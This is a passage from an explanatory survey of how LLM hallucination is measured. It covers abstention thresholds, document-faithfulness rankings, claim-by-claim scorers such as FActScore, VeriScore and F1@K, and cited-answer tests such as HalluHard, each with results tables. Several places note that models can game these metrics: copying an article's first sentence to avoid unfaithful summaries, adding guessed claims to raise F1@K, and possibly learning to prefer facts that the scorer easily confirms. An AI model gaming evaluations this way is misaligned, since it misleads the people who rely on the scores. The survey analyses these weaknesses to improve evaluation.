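| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per error, so its net score rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that search a collection of documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, so it rewards answers only above 80% confidence.

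Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it answers, so one model can be best at every penalty level. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately keeps its penalty from the products it tests. Buyers can therefore see how a product behaves as sold, but not whether it would be more careful if asked.

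The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. Its scoring looks different but leads to the same choice. A correct answer earns one point, an error earns nothing and declining earns *t*, so answering gives a higher expected score than declining only when *p* exceeds *t*.

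### Do models follow the threshold?

The rule assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right and will act on the estimate. The evidence so far is mixed. In the *Nature* paper's case study, four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they were still too confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

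Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The largest models have far more. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the option to abstain but not to the stakes set by the threshold.

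One possible reason is that the models could not estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked the model to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher (0.46 and 0.31). But when they were not given the probability, raising the threshold increased the share of questions they declined by only about three percentage points.

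Moon also had software decide whether to give the model's answer. The software prompted the model to assess whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the probability fell below the threshold. This worked as intended on questions similar to those used for calibration, and the models answered 46% of them at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon calibrated the software on one set of trivia questions and applied it at a threshold of 0.75 to a set about less familiar subjects, the result was worse than declining every question. A hospital using this method would need checked questions that resemble its own.

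Moon's main results come from small models and may not hold for the best ones. They still raise a doubt about the hallucination rates in AA-Omniscience, whose prompt tells every model that declining is better than a wrong answer. A low rate may result partly from that instruction, and someone who asks a chatbot the same question without it may get a guess. This could be fixed without new benchmarks. *I-CALM* (2026), which is intended for everyday use, puts the rewards for answering and declining into the prompt of an unmodified model. Moon reports that I-CALM's results depended far more on the reward for declining than on the penalty for errors.

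Another objection is that some errors do not come from missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight model configurations, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. They made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

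The same paper includes 500 everyday choices with a tempting wrong option. In the motivating example, a car wash is 50 meters away and the user asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On the full set, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182. A confidence threshold prevents errors only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong, but a model that follows a strong, misleading association may be confident.

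OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, correctly states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. But a model that abstains whenever it might be wrong may be of little use on difficult questions. The practical problem is deciding which answers are worth giving, and the experiments so far suggest that better grading will solve only part of it.

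### Summaries and answers from a supplied document

Tests with a supplied document measure faithfulness, so testers only have to compare the output with that document. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run the best-known ranking of this kind since 2023. Models must summarize documents using only what the documents contain, and a smaller model that Vectara trained for the purpose labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries labeled inconsistent.

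The original test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and by early 2025 the best models failed on about 1% or fewer. In November 2025 Vectara replaced it with a test of more than 7,700 articles from fields that include law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Several leading reasoning models then had hallucination rates above 10%. The higher rates reflect the new documents more than the models, and a rate measured on short news stories is a poor predictor of how often a model will hallucinate on a long contract.

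As in every pure test of faithfulness, a model could also get a hallucination rate of zero in this ranking by copying out the first sentence of each article. *FACTS Grounding*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, addresses this weakness by grading in two steps. Its 1,719 tasks each combine a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request, such as a summary or an answer to a question. LLM judges first reject responses that do not adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the rest. Google used three judges from different companies and averaged their verdicts, because a judge may favor text from its own model family. The top score at launch was about 84%.

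In December 2025, Google extended the test into the *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, which averages four scores: a revised version of the document test, questions answered from memory, questions that need web search, and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8%. The average is convenient for ranking models, but the document score alone is more useful for choosing a model to summarize contracts, because image questions could account for most of the points a model loses.

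Both rankings depend on a model to judge the output. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated the documents, questions and correct answers from one database, so a program could score the models' answers without an LLM judge. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, filled the database with invented people, organizations and facts, and software turned it into readable documents using fixed templates. The models could not have seen these documents in training.

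Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to combine information from several, for instance by counting or adding. A third group asks about things that are not in the collection, such as a person the documents never mention. Any specific answer to these questions is made up, and Roig defines the fabrication rate as the share of them that get a specific answer.

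Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at up to three lengths of supplied text. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the choice of words is. The study used 172 billion tokens, but about 99% of them were text the models read, so the total reflects many passes over long collections of documents rather than a similarly large variety of questions.

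| Model | Found facts that were there (32K tokens) | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

*Selected results from Roig, each at the temperature that suited the model best on that measure.*

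A model that is good at finding facts in a document may still invent them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about nine in ten of the facts that were in the documents, so they would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions. But Llama invented answers to half of the trap questions, which the documents did not answer, while GLM 4.5 Air did so for one in thirty.

Length affected some models far more than others. GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to almost 70%, while Qwen3 Next rose by three points. Roig also reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 11 models were tested at that length, and GLM 4.5, the best performer at shorter lengths, was not among them.

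The median model invented answers to about 25% of the trap questions at the shortest length. The share of all answers that are invented depends on how often users ask about something missing from the files. At a 25% rate, a company would get invented answers to about 1.3% of its questions if one in twenty concerned something missing, and to 12.5% if half did. A company can estimate its own proportion of such questions by counting how often its staff search for things that turn out not to exist.

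Roig's results date from the end of 2025 and don't include any models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or any of Google's Gemini models. The ranking is therefore out of date, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better. The method is less dated, because anyone can generate a new set of documents and run the test again.

### Several claims, omissions and errors in the source

A short question has one answer, and Vectara and Google give one verdict on each whole response. A summary with one unsupported detail therefore fails just as one with ten does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their theory, which counts a biography with one false statement as an error, though they suggest that measuring degrees of error would be natural.

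The threshold rule is also awkward for long texts. A 30-claim answer at 98% accuracy per claim has only about a 55% chance of being error-free, so a model that applied a 75% threshold to the whole response would withhold all of it. Leaving out the few least certain claims, or marking them as uncertain, would usually be more helpful, but a test that grades answers only as right, wrong or declined gives no credit for this.

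A short question also determines which fact the model must supply, whereas in a long answer the model chooses which facts to include. It can keep to familiar facts and avoid the obscure ones that AA-Omniscience tests, or it can add an obscure detail that nobody requested. A model that declines to answer a short question may still include a guess about the same fact in a longer text. An accuracy of 79% on difficult questions therefore does not imply any particular number of errors per page.

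A summary can also be dangerous because of what it omits. If a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy and the model's summary does not, every sentence in the summary can still be faithful to the record. Such a summary would pass Vectara's test, and it would fail *FACTS Grounding* only if the judges decided that it did not meet the user's request.

Finally, a faithfulness test treats the document as correct, so a summary that repeats a wrong dose from a clinic letter passes and one that corrects it fails. Roig's collection does not test whether a model would notice such a mistake, because its documents and answer key come from the same database and always agree.

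## Scoring long answers claim by claim

Researchers can score a response claim by claim instead of giving the whole response a single verdict. They have done this since 2023, mostly with software that follows the same basic procedure. They disagree about how to carry out almost every step, and their choices can change the score of the same text by tens of percentage points.

### The procedure on one paragraph

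1. **Choose prompts** that call for a long factual answer, such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and collect the model's answers.
2. **Split** each answer into atomic claims.
3. **Make each claim readable on its own.** "She won the Nobel Prize" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize", because the grader sees the claim without the surrounding text.
4. **Retrieve evidence** from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
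5. **Label** each claim by comparing it with the evidence. Some methods have only two labels, supported and not supported. Others distinguish between claims that the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't mention.
6. **Combine** the labels into a score for each answer, then average the scores.

Suppose a model writes this (invented) answer:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Her husband, Pierre, shared both prizes. She never drank coffee before noon. Her life is an inspiration to us all.

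| Claim after splitting and rewriting | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | Supported |
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband. | Supported |
| Pierre Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Marie Curie. | Supported |
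| Pierre Curie shared the 1911 chemistry prize with Marie Curie. | Contradicted (he died in 1906) |
| Marie Curie never drank coffee before noon. | No evidence either way |
| Marie Curie's life is an inspiration to us all. | Opinion |

The evidence supports six of the nine claims. Counting all nine gives a score of 6/9, or 67%. Leaving out the opinion raises it to 6/8, or 75%, and leaving out the coffee claim as well raises it to 6/7, or 86%. The last method is risky for judging a finished text, because a model could add any number of uncheckable details without lowering its score.

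Software usually does well at splitting simple text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. The answers were mostly plain descriptions of people, places and scientific subjects. Explanations and advice are harder to split because their claims depend on one another.

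### FActScore: biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the procedure in *FActScore*, using biographies. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked three systems to write about each. A model split the answers into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. A second group of annotators then labeled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the share of supported claims in an answer, averaged over all its answers except refusals. Every claim in an answer has equal weight.

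The scores, now dated, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. In all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those at the start. Zhao and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-4o.

Irrelevant claims lower a text's FActScore, so a low score does not always mean that many of its claims are false. About 12% of Perplexity's claims were unsupported and another 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated search results.

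Min and colleagues also define support relative to a particular source, so a true claim can count as unsupported. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, and this was marked unsupported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, seven were of this type, and three more were annotator errors. Wikipedia is a reasonable standard for biographies but would be a poor one for most legal or medical questions.

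Human labeling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. Its overall score for a model came within 2% of the human result. They used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models, which would have cost about $26,000 to label by hand. A model's overall score can be accurate even when many individual claims are labeled wrongly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

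### LongFact, SAFE and VeriScore: more topics, fewer empty claims

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies. Their prompt set, LongFact, has 2,280 questions on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4. Some are about "objects", such as a particular person or place, and others are about broad concepts. Their scorer, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, replaces vague references such as "it", discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence on the rest. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest. *MAD-Fact* (2025) later ran LongFact on a selection of older models, and GPT-4-Turbo again scored highest.

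Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE extracted many claims that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number". It produced four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best such museums, and that it is among the best in the world.

When extracted claims overlap, one correct or incorrect fact counts several times, which distorts the score. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It processes each sentence with its neighbors so that it can replace pronouns during extraction. It then uses each claim as a Google query and compares the claim with up to ten results. Three people compared its lists of claims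 with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore has since become a common starting point for other tools, including the faster scorer *VeriFastScore* (2025).

Song and colleagues tested 16 models on six kinds of prompt. In their results, which are now dated, GPT-4o had the highest average score. It scored 86.7 out of 100 on LongFact but only 56.7 on biographies and 51.5 on questions from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. On those questions, a Mistral model with just 7 billion parameters scored higher (54.8). A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions would have learned little from a ranking based on biographies.

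The same paper shows why an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When people compared 320 claims with the search results, they found 55% supported and fewer than 3% contradicted. The results did not settle the remaining 42% or so. Song and colleagues also examined a separate set of 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers. VeriScore had labeled one of these unsupported, a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the period together, and a more thorough search found nothing for or against the claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category, so its precision is better understood as the share of claims that a quick search can confirm.

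### FactBench: prompts from real users

A model wrote LongFact's questions, but people often ask chatbots for other things. For *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Software grouped the opening prompts by topic and removed those whose answers a web search could not check. Two models then rated the rest for clarity and general interest. The most common topics in the final set include travel itineraries, medical questions and recipes.

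To find difficult prompts, the researchers graded the answers in the original conversations with their own scorer, VERIFY. It sorts the parts of an answer into types, such as facts, instructions and disclaimers, and checks only the factual ones. For each claim it refines its Google query over five rounds, then labels the claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. The labels give each answer a hallucination score:

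> *H* = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(verifiable claims)

An answer with 30 verifiable claims, of which three are unsupported and two undecidable, scores 4/√30, or 0.73. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 16/√120, or 1.46. The formula penalizes long answers for containing more errors, even if their error rate is no higher, which suits a reader who might act on any of the claims.

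The 1,000 prompts with the highest scores became FactBench. The hard tier has 532 prompts from conversations with the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-4. The moderate tier has 332 prompts and the easy tier has 136, both from conversations with weaker models. Because the researchers selected prompts that had already produced bad answers, error rates on FactBench are higher than in ordinary use.

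According to VERIFY, GPT-4o's precision was 76% on the hard tier, 81% on the moderate tier and 92% on the easy tier. On the hard tier, the researchers also tried three other methods:

| Scoring method | GPT-4o's precision on the hard tier (2024) |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 57% |
| SAFE | 67% |
| VERIFY | 76% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 87% |

The highest and lowest figures for this one model are 30 points apart, while VERIFY's figures for the best and worst of the four models on the same tier differ by only seven points. According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, the scorers differ because FActScore's method cuts text into such small pieces that some lose the context needed to check them, and because Factcheck-GPT relies on its model's memory when a search finds nothing. A precision figure is therefore not very informative unless the scorer is known, and figures from different scorers should not be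 compared.

Style can also affect the result. Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower precision than the smaller 70B version, although VERIFY labeled fewer of its claims unsupported. The 405B model used more words such as "solid" and "well-known", and VERIFY tends to label claims with such words undecidable.

### F1@K and the choice of K

FActScore and FactBench measure only precision, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Wei and colleagues addressed this with a measure called F1@K, which also gives credit for the number of supported claims. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, then

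> Precision = *S* / *T*
>
> Recall = min(1, *S* / *K*)
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The person running the test chooses *K*, the number of supported claims needed for full recall.

Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 24 of them supported. Its precision is 0.8. At *K* = 64 its recall is 24/64, or 0.375, and F1 is about 0.51. At *K* = 20 its recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.89. The choice of *K* can also reverse a ranking:

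| Answer | K = 12 | K = 20 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 claims, all supported | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 30 claims, 24 supported | 0.89 | **0.89** | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 80 claims, 56 supported | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.82** | **0.78** |

*F1@K for three hypothetical answers, with the best in each column in bold.*

At *K* = 64, the answer with 24 unsupported claims scores well above the one with none. While *S* is below *K*, F1 simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*). Adding a claim that has probability *p* of being supported then raises the expected score if *p* is greater than *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current F1. For the 30-claim answer at *K* = 64, that threshold is about 26%. Adding ten more claims, only three of them supported, would raise F1 from 0.51 to 0.52 but lower precision from 80% to 68%. A high *K* therefore encourages guessing, much as right-or-wrong grading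 does on short questions.

Researchers have not agreed on a value for *K*. Song and colleagues set it separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims that the tested models produced, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for the shared conversations. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports F1@64 on LongFact and another prompt set, FACTORY. In OpenAI's chart of real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response. An answer with about seven correct claims and no errors would score only about 0.2 at *K* = 64, however well it answered the question.

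A median also depends on which models are tested, so adding several wordy models would lower the scores of concise ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer answers. In their results, an older version of GPT-3.5 that wrote about 16 sentences per response scored 56.0 on average, compared with 43.5 for a newer version that wrote fewer than nine.

A more basic problem is that F1@K counts all supported claims equally. If the metformin summary omitted any mention of kidneys but included 20 true statements about the drug's history, it would still have perfect recall at *K* = 20.

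### FactRBench: recall against a list of facts

Measuring recall properly requires a list of the facts that an answer should contain. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides such lists for FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 prompts, with 649 from FactBench and 447 from Reddit forums where moderators expect evidence-based answers. For the Reddit questions, the required facts come from popular human replies. For the others, the researchers collected answers from four leading models of 2024 and kept every claim that their scorer, VeriFact, labelled as supported. Recall is the share of these reference facts that a new answer contains.

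A reply can have perfect precision without fully answering the question. In one example, a user asks why English is not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English. (The question predates the executive order of March 2025 that made it official.) Llama 3.1 70B replied that English is widely spoken but that the country has no official language at the federal level. VeriFact gave the reply a precision of 100%, but its recall was 34% because it never explained why there was no official language.

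| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, all prompts | Recall, FactBench prompts | Recall, Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 52% | 77% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 48% | 69% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 44% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 37% | 54% | 13% |

*Selected results from Liu and colleagues.*

The overall recall figures combine two very different tests. As Liu and colleagues point out, GPT-4o and Claude had an advantage on the FactBench prompts because their own answers helped to define the reference facts. On the Reddit prompts, even GPT-4o included only 17% of the reference facts. But those lists average about 64 facts drawn from several people's replies, and a good answer would not include everything they mentioned. Neither 77% nor 17% therefore directly measures completeness. The lists are more useful for comparing models, provided that none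 of the models helped to write them.

VeriFact also tries to repair badly extracted claims. From one response about the price of gold, SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewelry would first have to disappear. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to FactBench prompts and found 12.7% of them incomplete, compared with 3.2% in the simpler texts. About half of the incomplete claims were missing a condition. SAFE also missed an average of 1.2 facts per answer about cause or timing.

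VeriFact uses three models to flag problems such as incomplete claims, and rewrites the claims. On a set of answers chosen because SAFE had done badly on them, it reduced the share of incomplete claims from 57% to 23%. When people completed the claims by hand, the label changed for about a quarter of them, most often because a claim labelled as supported no longer was. Incomplete extraction can thus make a model look more accurate than it is. In medical advice, for example, extraction could drop the last five words of "patients taking this drug can drink alcohol once the course is over", leaving a claim that needs different evidence.

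Recall based on a list of facts still counts trivia and warnings equally. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build their list from retrieved documents and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. The ratings become weights between 0 and 1, and weighted recall is the total weight of the included facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. Suppose the four facts included in the earlier metformin summary have a total weight of 2.25, and the four missing facts, among them the kidney warning, have a total weight of 3.0. Recall would then be 43% instead of 50%. In the paper's tests, models covered the most important facts better than the full list.

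Measured precision depends heavily on the evidence used to check the claims. In their study, GPT-4o mini scored only 13% on biographies of 183 people, while Zhao and colleagues measured over 90% for GPT-4o on the same people. The larger model is better, but probably not by that much. GPT-4o mini wrote about 28 claims per biography, but the retrieved evidence yielded about 11 facts on average, so it probably didn't cover many of the true claims. Most failed claims were unsupported by the evidence, and far fewer contradicted it.

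### FACTORY and the saturation of LongFact

By 2025, LongFact was saturated, meaning that the best models had almost no room left to improve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a harder set of prompts, *FACTORY*. They used Wikipedia titles to find passages in a large document collection and had a model write prompts from those passages. They removed prompts that could not be answered from the passages and those on which Llama models reached a precision of 60% or more. Then 39 people reviewed the remaining prompts, spending about five minutes on each, to make sure that it was clear, answerable from public sources and unlikely to have a different answer next year. They edited or rejected about a fifth. The final set has 10,156 prompts, including a hard split of 421.

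Chen and colleagues also had annotators judge the answers. The annotators checked 100 sentences per benchmark for each of six models from 2024 and 2025, spending about 12 minutes on each sentence. All six models could draw on retrieved documents.

| Prompt set | Typical precision, judged by people |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% |
| FactBench, hard tier | about 85% |
| FACTORY | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard split | about 60% |

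The 60% partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. They filled the hard split with questions on which some of the tested Claude and GPT models had only about 50% precision, so low scores for those models were inevitable. The 75% on the full set is more informative because only Llama models influenced the selection. Opinions can also lower precision on FactBench without being errors, and about 16% of its hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" that invite them.

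One LongFact prompt asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund. A model with search could answer by repeating the opening of the Wikipedia article, and a model without search has probably seen the same facts many times in its training data. Either model can also leave out anything it is unsure of. A FACTORY prompt asks what challenges the football coach Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons at Cape Town City and how the team did in league and cup competitions. Few pages cover this, and the question determines which facts the model has to supply. When Chen and colleagues replaced such prompts with general questions about the people and things in them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than on the original prompts but still worse than on older benchmarks. The difficulty therefore comes from both the obscure subjects and the specific questions.

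LongFact also contains some faulty questions, because nobody checked them all. One is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

OpenAI's results show how little room is left. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts from LongFact and FActScore but replaced the original scorers with its o3 model, which listed the claims in each response and checked them in batches of ten by browsing the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims it judged wrong:

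| Prompts | GPT-4o, no search | o3, no search | GPT-5 Thinking, no search | o3, with search | GPT-5 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.9% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| FActScore biographies | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

LongFact can still identify a model that makes unusually many errors, as o3 did. But without search, GPT-4o did slightly better on it than GPT-5 Thinking, a much stronger model released over a year later. The difference on the "objects" questions is three claims in a thousand, which a small bias in the grader could produce. The models differ more on the biographies because these include less famous people, but with search, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate on them also fell to 1%.

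A model with an error rate near 1% on LongFact can have a much higher one on other work. With search, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on ChatGPT traffic, over five times its LongFact rate. A *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* reported that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong in a separate test. By April 2026, OpenAI had stopped using LongFact and FActScore in the hallucination section of its system card, which for GPT-5.5 covers only conversations that users had flagged.

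Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory instead of answering a fixed set of questions. The first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones, including many obscure subjects that no benchmark designer would think of. A grading model then extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with Wikipedia or, for subjects without a Wikipedia page, with 133 selected websites.

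For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. For the other subjects, where the selected websites had usable evidence, that evidence supported 57.6% of claims. If only contradicted claims count as errors, GPT-5 mini looks about as accurate on the Wikipedia subjects as GPT-5 Thinking does on LongFact. But a reader checking one of these articles against Wikipedia would find no support for almost a third of its claims. Some of those claims are surely true, since the grader checked only the subject's own Wikipedia article, but nobody knows how many.

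### Scores from 2026

Researchers still use the harder prompt sets to test ways of making models more accurate. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) reports scores for small open models on FActScore's biographies, FactBench, FACTORY and two other sets. The team trained the models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. The training labels came from VeriScore, and GPT-5 rewrote the example answers to remove or soften the unreliable material.

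| Model | Biographies | FactBench | FACTORY | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, original | 43.5 | 78.3 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained to decline when unsure | 32.2 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained to select reliable material | 54.7 | 81.9 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 48.2 | 69.0 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to select reliable material | 61.1 | 77.5 | 66.2 | 71.8 |

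*Scores are F1@K from VeriScore, out of 100.*

These numbers combine precision and recall, so they can't be compared with the human-judged precision of 75% on FACTORY. They also come from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The comparison between the training methods is more useful. Declining whole questions reduced Qwen's average by 23 points, because a refusal contains no supported claims and scores zero, while leaving out only the doubtful parts raised the average by almost six points.

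Some of the gain may come from using VeriScore for both training and testing, since a model could learn to prefer facts that Google results easily confirm. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B with the VeriScore result itself as the reward, its average rose by less than two points. But the same reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average by over six points, so more than half of that model's improvement could have come from training on the measure alone.

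## Tests of cited answers in law, medicine and research

Scorers such as VeriScore search for their own evidence, so a claim can pass even if the answer cites no source. Professionals often need the source too. A judge wants to read the case behind an argument, and a doctor may need to know which guideline a dose comes from. Tests of cited answers therefore check whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim that cites it.

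### HalluHard and its judge

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, published a set of 950 opening questions in February 2026:

- 250 legal questions. Of these, 200 come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research products. A model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- 250 medical questions, which GPT-5 mini wrote from clinical guidelines such as those of NICE, the body that advises the health service in England.
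- 250 research questions, which GPT-5 mini wrote from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30.
- 200 programming questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

In one of the legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that the mechanic talked the night before about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to determine whether a court would admit this testimony.

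A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each answer, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. In the legal version, every sentence that relies on a legal authority must end with a citation.

An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, then checks the answers on law, medicine and research:

1. It extracts claims that come with a source, and skips statements of uncertainty.
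2. It searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising results in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the most relevant passages (about 1,500 words at most).
4. It gives one verdict on whether the source exists as cited, and another on whether the source fully supports the claim.

If the evidence is inconclusive, a model with its own web search checks the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails verification.

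SAFE, by contrast, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, which seldom include details from tables or footnotes. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a claim that the benchmark SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". Someone who checked only the title would accept the claim, because it cites the right paper with the right details, but the paper says that the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

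To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields and judged five random claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and judged each answer as a whole. An answer fails if it installs or imports something that does not exist, calls a nonexistent function, or gives a real function an invented argument.

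| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
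| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

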